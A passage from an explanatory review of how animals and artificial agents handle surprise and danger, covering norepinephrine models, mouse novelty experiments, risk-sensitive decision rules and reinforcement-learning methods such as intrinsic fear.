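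Of the animal defenses, freezing transfers least well to robots. It protects a rat because movement attracts a predator's attention and can trigger an attack, but a robot has no predator to hide from. Stopping helps when the robot itself is the danger, because a heavy machine does less harm standing still. It doesn't protect anyone when the danger is a forklift, whose driver is less likely to notice a motionless robot, or when the robot has stopped across a fire exit, much as a driverless car can block a road by stopping in it. In those cases the robot should make itself easy to see and move out of the way.

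## Surprise as a signal to relearn: norepinephrine and unexpected uncertainty

An animal can misjudge danger when its knowledge of its surroundings is out of date. According to several theories of the brain chemical norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline), a strong enough surprise means the animal's model of the situation no longer applies, so the brain should interrupt what it is doing and relearn.

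Most of the brain's norepinephrine comes from the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus whose fibers reach almost all of the brain. Its neurons respond strongly to novelty, and also when a reward starts to follow a cue, stops following it or switches to another cue. Its wide reach and sensitivity to change made it a natural candidate for a general alarm.

Dayan and Yu (2002), in *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty*, suggested that norepinephrine signals a radical mismatch between sensory input and what the brain expects. Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, developed this idea into a full model with two kinds of uncertainty. In that model, acetylcholine, another brain chemical, signals expected uncertainty, which is known unreliability, such as that of a weather forecast that is usually wrong one day in ten. Norepinephrine signals unexpected uncertainty,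 which is surprise large enough to suggest that the rules have changed, as when the forecasts suddenly become much worse. In 2006, Dayan and Yu proposed that brief bursts of norepinephrine also act as an interrupt signal when something changes unexpectedly within a familiar task.

*Network reset* (Bouret and Sara, 2005) proposes that bursts of activity in the locus coeruleus help reorganize networks in the mammalian brain, much as chemicals similar to norepinephrine do in crustaceans. Those chemicals abruptly halt activity in a network of neurons and reorganize the same neurons into a new network that produces different behavior.

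### When to stop trusting a cue

Suppose a light over one of two doors shows a rat where to find food. The rat thinks there is a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) that the rules have changed. If they have, the light is right only half the time, so it is useless.

Now the light points to the wrong door. By Bayes' rule, the rat should multiply the odds of a change by

chance of a failure if the rules have changed ÷ chance of a failure if they have not

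If the light used to be right 90% of the time, this is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. If it used to be right 60% of the time, it is 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25.

| Failures in a row | Odds of a change, 90% cue | Odds of a change, 60% cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.02 |

After three failures of the reliable light, a change is more likely than not. With the unreliable light, a change is still very unlikely after three failures and becomes more likely than not only after 21 in a row. The same distinction may explain why hippocampal neurons stopped reacting to an escape platform that moved on every trial.

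Yu and Dayan's model makes this comparison with two numbers. ACh, named after acetylcholine, is the estimated chance that the cue is wrong on any one trial. NE, named after norepinephrine, is the current doubt that the animal is following the right cue at all. When the cue fails, the animal should conclude that the rules have changed if

NE > ACh ÷ (0.5 + ACh)

The threshold is 0.17 for the 90% cue and 0.44 for the 60% cue. After two failures of the 90% cue, the odds are 0.25, which equals a doubt of 0.20. This is already above the threshold, so the third failure is decisive, as in the table. The rule is the same Bayesian calculation in another form. The full model also revises its estimate of the cue's reliability, which the example keeps fixed.

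Under this rule, the two chemicals work against each other. More acetylcholine raises the threshold, so the animal attributes more failures to chance. When Yu and Dayan halved norepinephrine in a simulation, the model kept relying on an outdated cue, noticing one change late and missing the next. When they halved acetylcholine, the model often detected changes that hadn't happened. Halving both impaired the model less than halving either one alone.

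Older drug experiments fit these separate roles for acetylcholine and norepinephrine. Nicotine, which mimics acetylcholine, makes animals and people rely less on a cue that is sometimes wrong, and scopolamine, which blocks acetylcholine, makes rats rely on it more. Drugs that affect norepinephrine do not consistently change performance in that task, but they do matter when the rules change. In a 1990 experiment, rats learned a route through a maze by location, and then had to follow visual cues instead. Rats given idazoxan, which raises norepinephrine, learned the new rule faster. However, Yu and Dayan built their model with these results in mind, so they are not an independent test of it.

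The boundary between expected and unexpected uncertainty also depends on what the animal knows. As Yu and Dayan acknowledge, an animal that has lived through many rule changes can come to expect them. The acetylcholine signal in their model also combines epistemic uncertainty with pure chance, and a curious agent has to separate the two to avoid the noisy TV problem.

### The same arousal, opposite lessons

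Some surprises are flukes, and an animal that relearned after every surprise would keep discarding good knowledge. In *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, Li, Marble and colleagues (2026) tested how arousal relates to learning when a surprise signals a lasting change and when it does not. A "latent state" is the hidden situation that produces what a person observes. For example, if a favorite restaurant serves a terrible soup, the hidden cause may be a substitute cook.

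In each trial, 63 people saw two colored patches for a fifth of a second, reproduced both colors from memory and predicted the next two. In one block of trials, the typical color sometimes jumped to a new value and stayed near it. In the other, it drifted slowly, and occasionally a random color appeared that had no bearing on what followed. The researchers told people which rule applied. The locus coeruleus is tiny and hard to record from in people, so the researchers measured indirect signs of its activity: the width of the pupil and the P3a, an early electrical response at the front of the scalp.

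Both signs increased when a color was likely to mark a change of state, whichever rule applied. In the block with lasting changes, people with a stronger response on a given trial moved their next prediction further toward the color they had just seen, while in the block with flukes, a stronger response went with a smaller shift. Li and colleagues think the arousal marks a switch to a new mental context, and that what people learn depends on whether they expect that context to last. In the block with flukes, pupils also widened again around the time of the next prediction, as though people were switching back to the earlier context.

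The team registered all five of its main hypotheses in advance, which strengthens the result, but the evidence is correlational. Mental effort and other brain chemicals, including acetylcholine, also widen the pupil. The second widening came slightly after participants made their predictions. Li and colleagues attribute this delay to the pupil's slow response, but it remains unclear whether the brain signal came early enough to affect the prediction.

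### One alarm or several

Yu and Dayan considered norepinephrine suitable for a global alarm partly because recordings at the time suggested that locus coeruleus neurons behave much alike. Newer recordings show considerable differences among them. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* (Su, Kosillo and colleagues, 2026) traced every branch of 132 of these neurons in mice. Together they reached every major brain region and the spinal cord, but most had one main target. Neurons near the top of the locus coeruleus connected mainly to the forebrain, and those near the bottom to the hindbrain and spinal cord.

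The team then recorded from 241 neurons in 19 mice that chose between two water tubes, whose chances of paying out changed over time. All but one of the neurons fired more just after the signal to choose, so part of the activity does look global. The rest varied:

- Neurons near the top tended to fire more when a mouse switched tubes than when it stayed with the same one.
- Those that reached the cortex tended to track reward prediction error, firing more the better the outcome was than the mouse expected.
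- Other neurons fired when no water came, whether or not the mouse had expected any.
- Neurons near the bottom tended to be more active just before a mouse ignored the signal to choose.

The activity during switches fits a reset in the cortex, but the prediction errors fit it less well, because a general surprise signal should respond to bad surprises as well as good ones, and these neurons responded most to good ones. Still, a neuron's position explained only about 15 to 17% of the variation in the signals for switching and for ignoring, so the nucleus has a loose gradient of these signals rather than a separate region for each.

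Silencing different parts of the system can have opposite effects. Kabanova, Fedorov and Eschenko (2024), in *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, trained rats to find chocolate milk at the ends of three arms of an eight-armed maze, then moved it to three other arms. In some rats, an engineered receptor let a drug quiet the locus coeruleus neurons that connect to the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in adjusting behavior. In others, the drug could quiet neurons throughout the locus coeruleus. The researchers measured perseveration, or persisting with what no longer works, by counting the empty arms a rat entered before its first correct choice.

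Quieting the neurons that connect to the cingulate cortex increased perseveration, as Yu and Dayan's model would predict. Quieting neurons across the nucleus reduced perseveration, mostly in the first two trials after the move, which is the opposite of what the model would predict. Neither treatment changed how fast the rats learned the new locations.

These results need repeating. The experiment silenced the cingulate pathway in only five rats, and staining showed the engineered receptor in only about 2% of their locus coeruleus neurons, though it may have missed some. Kabanova and colleagues examined perseveration after finding no effect on several other measures. Temporarily shutting down the cingulate cortex itself had no detectable effect, which is odd if its supply of norepinephrine matters. In eight other rats, the injections accidentally destroyed most of the locus coeruleus, and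 these rats adapted more slowly to the new locations, even though quieting about half of the nucleus for a session seemed to help.

Suppressing the nucleus in a third way, with the drug clonidine, impaired learning from rewards that were smaller than expected. In *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning driven by negative prediction error*, Brink, Lui and Corbit (2025) taught rats that each of several cues meant they could earn food. They then presented two of the cues together but gave only one pellet. Untreated rats later responded less to a cue from this pair than to one that had always been followed by the full reward. Rats given clonidine showed no such difference. Each group had only nine rats, but the result suggests that the nucleus helps animals lower expectations that have become too high.

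Together, these experiments make a single global reset unlikely. The locus coeruleus probably helps animals abandon outdated expectations, but different groups of its neurons seem to act on different parts of the brain. What an animal then learns depends on the kind of change it thinks has happened.

### Resetting is not caution

An animal that has discarded its old model might hold back until it has a new one, but it might equally try something else at once. The rats given idazoxan adopted the new rule sooner when the maze changed, and did not become hesitant. Su and colleagues' mice switched to the other water tube, which is a way of exploring. The mice that ignored the signal to choose did hold back in a sense, but this depended on how much reward they had recently received, so they may have lost interest.

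Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005) proposed another influential theory in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*, in which the locus coeruleus has two modes. Brief bursts of activity help an animal concentrate on a task that is going well. Steadily high activity makes its behavior more variable, so that it abandons a failing strategy and searches for a better one. This variability is useful when the worst result is a missed meal, but a damselfish that responds to an unfamiliar smell by trying things at random may not survive.

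After Yu and Dayan's model detects a change, it waits ten trials before guessing which cue to follow next. But this waiting period is an assumption they added, and the simulated animal loses nothing by waiting. The threshold rule also ignores harm, so losing a food pellet and losing a leg count equally as evidence that the rules have changed. An animal that risks losing a leg should stop well before the evidence is conclusive.

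### An agent that learns faster when it fails

Many AI systems stop learning once their developers deploy them, and so cannot adapt when conditions change. Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, addresses this with a reinforcement learning agent that has an internal signal called "stress", modeled on norepinephrine. At each step, the agent updates the signal as follows:

new stress = 0.95 × old stress + 0.05 × size of any unexpected loss

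Pleasant surprises add nothing. Stress then sets the learning rate, which is how much each experience changes the agent's behavior:

learning rate = normal rate × (1 + 5 × tanh(stress))

The tanh function rises from 0 toward 1 as stress grows, so a highly stressed agent learns up to six times as fast as normal.

Tiwari tested this on a standard simulated task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. After 500 attempts, the program roughly tripled gravity and doubled the weight of the pole without notice. The EILS agent failed at first, its stress rose, and its learning rate climbed to about six times normal. It regained 90% of its earlier performance within 50 attempts, while an ordinary agent never recovered.

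The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the ordinary agent's learning rate had already fallen close to zero on a fixed schedule. A fairer comparison would use an agent that kept learning at a constant rate. Tiwari also tested a version of EILS whose stress had no effect on learning, and reports that it failed too, but gives no numbers for it.

A more basic limitation of EILS as a model of caution is that it reacts only after things have gone wrong. An unfamiliar object that has done no harm causes no stress. One unexpected loss of size 1 raises stress from 0 to 0.05 and the learning rate by about a quarter. It takes 14 such losses in a row to bring stress to half the level it would eventually reach. The agent could keep learning despite this delay because the program set the pole upright again after every fall, but a robot that falls on a staircase may not get another try.

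EILS also adjusts how randomly the agent acts, using a second signal that rises when the agent predicts its surroundings badly. According to the published formula, poor predictions make the agent act less randomly, which would be a mild form of caution. But Tiwari describes the results as if poor predictions made the agent act more randomly, so it is unclear how the agent behaves in unfamiliar surroundings.

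Faster relearning can be dangerous when a surprise may be hazardous. The agent needs new experience to relearn, and if it gathers that experience by acting normally, it exposes itself to risks it has not yet learned about. A high learning rate can also overwrite useful knowledge, including safety rules unrelated to the surprise. Tiwari acknowledges that an agent that is too sensitive may mistake noise for a real change. A faulty sensor could then lead it to unlearn something true.

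An agent could avoid much of this by setting a lower threshold for caution than for relearning. In the example of the 90% cue, one failure raises the chance that the rules have changed to about 5%, which is far too low to justify discarding the old model. But a 5% chance is enough reason to pause if acting under changed rules would do a hundred times as much harm as the action normally does good.

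Suppose an agent maintains a company's databases, and a routine command that has worked for a year fails. An agent like EILS would change its behavior quickly after repeated failures, while still working on the live data. A more careful agent would stop changing the live data after the first failure and try the command on a copy. It would also keep its old procedure, because the failure may be a fluke, like the random colors in Li and colleagues' experiment. It would have good reason to relearn only if the command kept failing on the copy, and it could do most of that learning there, where mistakes do little harm.

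## Cautious exploration as a rational gamble

An agent that pauses after one failed command accepts a small, certain loss to avoid a small chance of a large one. Several researchers think wary animals make the same bet. On this view, an animal does best to edge up to a strange object and back away, because approaching it could either yield information or kill the animal.

### When a needless pause pays

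The simplest version of the argument comes from evolutionary medicine. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, compares defenses such as anxiety, pain and coughing to smoke detectors, whose frequent false alarms are the price of avoiding a catastrophe. An animal that is unsure whether danger is present should respond if

chance of danger > cost of responding ÷ cost of ignoring real danger

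In Nesse's example, fleeing from a noise that might be a lion burns 100 calories, and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. Fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%.

An animal should pause when the probability of a loss times its size exceeds what the animal would lose by pausing. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 10, which justifies a pause that loses 5. The pause proves needless in 99 cases out of 100, but it is still the right choice each time. Nesse, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, recalls not believing such calculations at first. The calculations imply that Heinrich's hand-reared ravens were not necessarily making a mistake when they leapt about in front of harmless objects.

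They also imply that switching off a defense will usually do no harm but will occasionally do a great deal of it. Nesse's medical example is cough medicine, which is mostly safe but can lead to pneumonia when taken after surgery. A long run of harmless results is therefore weak evidence that a defense is unnecessary.

The rule assumes the response gives complete protection. If pausing prevents only half of the losses, it saves 5 in the example above, for a net benefit of zero. More information also changes the calculation, because an animal that can better distinguish lions from wind can safely have fewer false alarms.

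A further assumption is that the animal makes only one decision. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that decides repeatedly. The animal uses one unit of food reserves at each step, gains two if it forages, starves at zero and reproduces at ten. If it forages while a predator is present, it dies. Raising the chance of a predator from 5% to 20% made the best policy bolder, with the animal waiting for a stronger warning before fleeing. Fleeing only postponed the meal to a time that was just as dangerous on average, and left the animal hungrier.

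This reversal disappears if fleeing uses up no reserves, and an animal should still wait if a dangerous period is likely to end soon. When Trimmer and colleagues added a constant risk of death from other causes, the best policy became more cautious as predators increased, then bolder once predators were common. In a series of decisions, then, holding back helps mainly if the danger passes or the animal learns something in the meantime.

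### Waiting for the danger to pass

*Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations* (Bach, 2015) shows mathematically when an animal that has already decided to approach a reward does better by waiting for danger to pass. Suppose a rat can collect a food pellet that sometimes comes with a shock. If the shock is equally likely at any moment and the pellet may disappear, waiting only risks losing the pellet. But in nature, the food that attracts prey may also alert a predator, which loses interest after a while. The threat is then highest just as the food appears.

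The rat should choose the arrival time that maximizes

chance the reward is still there × gain − chance of attack × loss

In the table's invented example, the gain is 10 and the loss is 20. The chance of attack starts at 40% and halves every second, while the chance that the food is still there halves every four seconds.

| Seconds waited | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net value | Net value if the loss is 40 |
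|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | −6.0 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The best delay is a little over two seconds, and it grows to about three and a half if the loss doubles. Bach proved that some delay is optimal whatever the exact shape of the curves, as long as threat and reward both decline and the expected loss falls faster than the expected gain at first and levels off sooner. The proof also assumes that the animal knows the gains and losses, that these simply add up, that the animal moves without error, and that its time at the food does not depend on when it sets out.

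People should wait longer when they have more to lose if they expect threat to fade in this way, but the size of the loss should not affect the delay if they expect constant threat. Bach tested this on 83 people in four experiments, using a game much like the sleeping-predator game described earlier. Tokens appeared at random moments and disappeared after 1.25 seconds on average. The predator was equally likely to wake at any time, so waiting was pointless. Yet people started later when the predator was more dangerous and when they had more tokens to lose. The same pattern appeared in one experiment that replaced the predator with "static noise", although people were faster overall.

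These delays are hard to reconcile with the view that the behavioral inhibition system makes animals stop to gather information. Waiting in the game gave people no information, and they could decide before a token appeared whether to go. But Bach arrived at the alternative explanation partly by working backward from the delays, which lost people tokens, to the expectation about threat that would have justified them. A follow-up, *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, supports the idea more directly. People delayed less when delay increased the threat, and in a task with no threat they acted as if threat and reward went together. The follow-up could not establish that this expectation caused the delays.

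### Twenty-six mice and a new object

In Bach's model, the animal already knows what it stands to gain and lose, but an animal facing an unfamiliar object doesn't. It can learn from each visit.

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues let 26 mice get used to an open arena, then put a new object near one corner and tracked each mouse's nose and tail. Every mouse at first approached the object cautiously, keeping its tail behind its nose, and some later approached confidently, with the tail exposed.

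Shen and colleagues sorted these mice into three groups and modeled each mouse separately. The 12 brave mice switched to confident visits, made many of them and then lost interest. The 5 intermediate mice also switched but did not lose interest. The 9 timid mice never made a confident visit. They kept coming back cautiously, usually less often over time.

At each step, the simulated mouse can stay away from the object, visit it cautiously or visit it confidently. It acts as if a predator might detect it there, although the real arena had no predator.

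**A learned hazard function.** This is the mouse's estimate of the chance that a predator has detected it, which rises the longer it stays:

hazard now = hazard one step ago + (1 − hazard one step ago) × added chance

If each step carries a 10% chance of harm, the cumulative hazard rises from 10% to 19% to 27% over three steps. It returns to zero when the simulated mouse goes back to safety, so repeated short visits make sense. Each uneventful visit lowers the mouse's estimate of the hazard. The hazard of a longer visit includes that of its early steps, so a safe short visit also makes a longer one seem less dangerous, and the mouse gradually stays longer.

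The mouse starts with a pool of curiosity about the object, which rewards it for gathering information. Visits drain the pool, but it slowly refills, as if the mouse were forgetting what it had learned or expected the object to change. A cautious visit yields slightly less information per step, perhaps because the mouse is also watching for predators, but gives it a better chance of escape.

**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Suppose that 95 visits in 100 are worth 2 each and the other 5 are worth −20 each. The average visit is worth 0.9, so an animal that cares only about the average should go. The worst half of the visits average −0.2 and the worst tenth average −9, so an animal that judges by either should stay away. Gagne (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, argues that CVaR suits planning by people and animals, who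 face rare disasters such as car accidents and predation. Gagne also reanalyzed people's choices in a standard decision task and found substantial risk aversion that had looked like mere persistence. Shen and colleagues apply CVaR afresh at each step because this version takes less computation.

Without risk aversion and travel costs, the value of a visit is roughly

information − chance of detection × chance of failing to escape × cost of death

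Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a confident visit yields 10 units of information, a cautious one yields 9, and death subtracts 100. If the mouse is detected, its chance of failing to escape is 50% on a confident visit and 20% on a cautious one. At a 10% chance of detection, the confident visit is worth 5 units and the cautious one 7, so the mouse keeps its tail back. Once the estimated chance of detection falls below about 3%, the confident visit is worth more, and the mouse becomes bolder without any change in temperament.

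### How timid mice stay timid

How quickly the estimate falls depends on how firmly the mouse holds it. Shen and colleagues represent the mouse's belief with a beta distribution, which works like a record of past visits. Beta(1,9) is equivalent to having made 1 dangerous visit and 9 safe ones, and Beta(10,90) to 10 and 90. The estimated hazard is 10% in both cases, and each new safe visit adds one to the second number.

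| New safe visits | Flexible belief, Beta(1,9) | Rigid belief, Beta(10,90) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Ten safe visits halve the flexible estimate, but the rigid one takes 100 to halve. When Shen and colleagues fitted the model to the mice, the brave mice had flexible beliefs, low hazard estimates for long visits and little risk aversion. The timid mice had rigid beliefs, higher estimates and more risk aversion. Their estimates for the shortest visits differed much less, which is why every mouse could start out the same way.

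The timid mice's curiosity then fades before their caution does. In the invented example, suppose that after ten visits a mouse's interest has fallen to a sixth of its original level, so a cautious visit yields 1.5 units of information. The visit is still worth 0.5 to the flexible mouse, whose hazard estimate is now 5%, but about −0.3 to the rigid mouse, which stays away until its curiosity recovers. Because the rigid mouse visits rarely and briefly, it doesn't collect the evidence that would reassure it. Shen and colleagues call this self-censoring. Their model predicts that even these mice would eventually become confident, since nothing bad happens, but the experiment was too short to show whether they did.

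Self-censoring can happen even when an animal reasons well. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, imagined a fox that decides whether to dig up burrows, each holding either a rabbit or a badger. In good environments a quarter of the burrows hold badgers, and in bad ones three quarters do. The fox at first considers the two environments equally likely, and it follows the best possible learning strategy. If its first four burrows hold a badger, a rabbit and two more badgers, it puts the chance of a bad environment at 90% and stops digging, so it learns nothing more.

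After 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in good environments wrongly thought they were probably in a bad one. Only 0.2% made the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too optimistic keeps digging and soon meets badgers. A more optimistic learning rule would make fewer foxes wrongly pessimistic, but foxes would do worse on average. Some needless caution therefore comes with learning from one's own experience. An animal might avoid some of it by watching bolder neighbors, as Shen and colleagues suggest.

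### The dopamine account

Akiti and colleagues explain the same mice's behavior without invoking planning or imagined predators. They focus on dopamine in the tail of the striatum, which responds to novel things before an animal knows what they predict. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (Menegas, Babayan and colleagues, 2017) had reported strong responses to new cues there, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum did not respond to new cues until a reward had followed them.

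Akiti and colleagues recorded dopamine in 15 mice and found that the signal rose around the moment of retreat. Mice with larger responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. The team also destroyed the dopamine neurons that connect to this region in 17 mice and compared these mice with 17 controls. All the mice began cautiously, but more of those without the neurons went on to visit the object confidently. The neurons therefore seem to limit later engagement more than they cause the initial wary approach.

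In the team's model, a mouse gives a new object a default level of threat, based on how physically striking it is. On each early visit, the object seems more dangerous than the mouse predicted on the way there, and this prediction error raises the threat it predicts on the next approach. A mouse can therefore become more afraid over its first several visits, even though they are harmless. Because nothing bad happens at the object, the default threat gradually fades, and later so does the threat predicted on the way. If the predicted threat passes a threshold, the mouse stops approaching and so stops learning about the object. The mouse starts out cautious because it is uncertain about the threat.

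Timid mice stay cautious in both models, but for different reasons. In Akiti and colleagues' model, the predicted threat rises before it falls, whereas in Shen and colleagues' model it only falls, but curiosity falls faster. Hiding food in the object partway through an experiment could distinguish the two models. If Shen and colleagues are right, a timid mouse should then approach more boldly than a mouse that meets the object and the food together for the first time, because the timid mouse already has some evidence that the object is safe. If Akiti and colleagues are right, a timid mouse whose predicted threat is near its peak should approach less boldly than the newcomer.

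Shen and colleagues' model explains more of the behavior, including why visits are short, why they lengthen and why timid mice keep returning. Recordings from dopamine neurons and experiments that damaged them directly support the dopamine model. The two models may be compatible, since dopamine could set the hazard prior or the imagined severity of an attack.

A comparison with familiar objects supports the distinction between novelty and surprise. Nine mice that met a familiar object in an arena where they did not expect it also approached cautiously at first, but soon exposed their tails. Akiti and colleagues conclude that unexpectedness triggers the wary approach, while unfamiliarity delays the tail exposure that follows.

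Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also affects how mice weigh threat against reward. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) had thirsty mice fetch water near a "monster" that charged noisily when they came close. A bigger monster caused a larger dopamine response and more avoidance. Neurons with D1 dopamine receptors promoted avoidance, while those with D2 receptors helped the mice overcome it. Over several sessions the mice fetched more water but still ran back to shelter unusually fast, so they had apparently learned to act despite the threat without forgetting it.

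The hunger experiment described earlier tests the rational view, because a hungry animal has good reason to accept more risk. Kamath and colleagues found that hungry and well-fed mice had similar dopamine responses on their first few visits to the object, but the response faded faster in the hungry mice. Activating hunger neurons in well-fed mice also reduced the response and made them explore for longer. Quieting the same neurons in hungry mice had the opposite effects.

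In Shen and colleagues' terms, hunger looks more like a flexible belief about danger than a lower starting estimate of it. This is a problem for a strictly rational account, because hunger should change how much risk is worth taking, but it is not evidence that an object is safe. However, the hungry mice spent longer at the object over a similar number of visits, so they may simply have had more evidence.

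### What the mice cannot settle

Shen and colleagues could not tell whether a timid mouse expects danger or weighs the worst outcomes heavily. A high hazard estimate with mild risk aversion fitted a timid mouse about as well as a lower estimate with strong risk aversion. They could fit the full range of behavior by varying only the hazard priors, without any risk aversion, but not by varying only risk aversion, with the same prior for every mouse. The data therefore support differences in expectation, but they do not show that mice use CVaR.

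The model assigned less risk aversion to the mice with the familiar object than to the brave mice that met a new one. If risk aversion is a stable trait, familiarity with one object should not change it, so the two groups may instead differ in their beliefs about hazard. A longer experiment could help separate the two explanations, because evidence eventually outweighs initial beliefs, whereas risk aversion continues to affect behavior after the animal has learned everything it can.

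A good fit is also weaker evidence for the model than it may seem, because Shen and colleagues fitted nine parameters for each mouse to only four or five summary measures of its behavior. They did not test the fitted model on new mice. The model cannot reproduce the behavior of mice whose visits become shorter, and it treats every approach as either cautious or confident, although real approaches vary continuously. It also assumes that a predator is just as likely to detect a cautious mouse as a confident one.

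### Computing caution from beliefs and stakes

For a designer, whether a machine could calculate this way matters more than whether mice do. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, built a planning program that combines uncertain beliefs about its environment with CVaR. They showed that its policy is cautious about both what the agent does not know and what depends on chance, and that it clearly outperformed the existing methods they compared it with.

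A simpler agent could use the smoke detector rule directly. Suppose it pays a company's bills and receives a $1,000 invoice from a new supplier. It estimates a 1% chance of fraud, and asking an employee to check costs $5 in staff time. The expected loss from paying unchecked is $10, so it asks. If its estimate is the mean of a Beta(1,99) distribution, it falls to 0.5% after 100 genuine invoices, and checking a $1,000 invoice then only breaks even. The expected loss on a $10,000 invoice would still be $50, so the agent should keep asking about invoices of that size.

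The agent also avoids the timid mouse's problem, because checking an invoice reveals whether it is genuine. If the agent refused to deal with new suppliers, it would learn nothing about them, like the fox that stops digging. Nesse's condition about protection also applies here, because checking works only if the employee can recognize fraud.

A designer can set the hazard prior and the risk aversion separately in a machine, but not in a mouse. The prior should express ignorance, and evidence should override it. Risk aversion should reflect how bad the worst outcomes are, and it should remain after the agent has learned all it can. Neither setting helps with a danger that the agent has not represented, since conditional value at risk (CVaR) can only give more weight to outcomes already in the model.

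Full planning of this kind also takes a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues' program looked only five steps ahead in a world with a handful of states, and they suggest that animals may rely on quick habits that approximate the calculation. Another difficulty is that the danger may be an opponent. They point out that a sophisticated predator would wait until its prey had decided that the place was safe. A fraudster could similarly send a hundred small, genuine invoices before a fake one.

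## The case for giving artificial agents something like fear

An agent that learns only by trial and error must suffer or cause a harm before it can learn to avoid it. Animals often need much less experience of harm. Calvin and colleagues' rats became wary of the robot after its first attack, and fish that smelled a neighbor's injured skin came to fear unfamiliar things without being injured themselves. An artificial agent can also forget a danger it has learned. Some researchers therefore want to give agents a separate, lasting signal that predicts harm and changes what the agent does. They call this signal fear, although it need not involve any feeling.

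### How a learning agent forgets danger

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018, revised from a 2016 paper) explains how deep Q-networks (DQNs) forget to avoid disasters. A DQN is a neural network that estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action, and it trains on a store of the agent's experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid disasters, they make up a shrinking share of its training. The network's estimates for those situations drift, and the agent returns to them. A harsher penalty does not solve the problem, because the penalty leaves the store along with the experience it belongs to.

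In a toy game built to show this, a player on a hill earns more points the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The simple solution is to move up when below a certain height and down when above it. The DQN found a good policy early on, but with further training it collapsed into always moving up, and the player repeatedly fell off.

### Intrinsic fear, step by step

The proposed remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that learns only about danger:

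1. The designer specifies which states count as catastrophes. The agent only has to recognize them after the fact.
2. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last few states before it into a danger store and the earlier ones into a safe store. The number of states it counts as dangerous is the fear radius.
3. The second network, the fear model, learns to estimate the chance that a state will soon lead to catastrophe. Half of its training examples always come from the danger store, so it keeps practicing on disasters long after the agent has stopped having them.
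4. The program multiplies this estimate by a fixed number, the fear factor, and subtracts the result from the target that the DQN learns toward.

The target then becomes

target = reward + best value expected from the next state − fear factor × predicted chance of catastrophe

The standard rule also discounts future value slightly, which the published formula leaves out. In this example, the player in the hill game stands near the edge and earns about 1 point per turn. The fear factor is 40, as in the experiment, and the other numbers are invented.

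| Move | Reward | Value expected next | Chance of catastrophe | Target without fear | Target with fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 50 | 0.30 | 51 | 39 |
| Down | 1 | 49 | 0.05 | 50 | 48 |

Without fear, moving up looks slightly better than moving down, but with fear it looks much worse. If the network's current estimate for moving up is 45 and an update shifts it a tenth of the way toward its target, the estimate rises to 45.6 without fear and falls to 44.4 with it.

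In the hill game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In a second game, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a fear radius of five moves often failed because the warning came too late to save the pole, so the researchers widened it to 20. Replaying catastrophes more often to an ordinary DQN did not help. Apparently the agent needs a warning zone around a disaster as well as a memory of it.

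Results on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, were more mixed. In Asteroids, the agents with fear scored higher and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In Freeway, they learned to cross the road, while the ordinary DQN never scored. In Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often, and Lipton and colleagues suspect the agents traded lives for points.

A penalty for approaching danger could also make an agent too timid to do its job. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, then fear lowers the average reward by at most

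fear factor × ε

With the factor of 0.5 used for Atari and an ε of 2%, the loss is at most 0.01. With the factor of 40 from the hill game, the same ε allows a loss of up to 0.8, which is large when the highest possible reward is 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only when an agent can perform well while rarely going near danger, and many jobs worth giving to a robot don't allow that.

### Learning fear from someone else's warning

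Intrinsic fear keeps an agent from forgetting past disasters, but it cannot prevent the first one because the fear model learns only from disasters that have already happened. A parent can warn a child about a hot stove without letting the child touch it. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to give an agent the same kind of warning.

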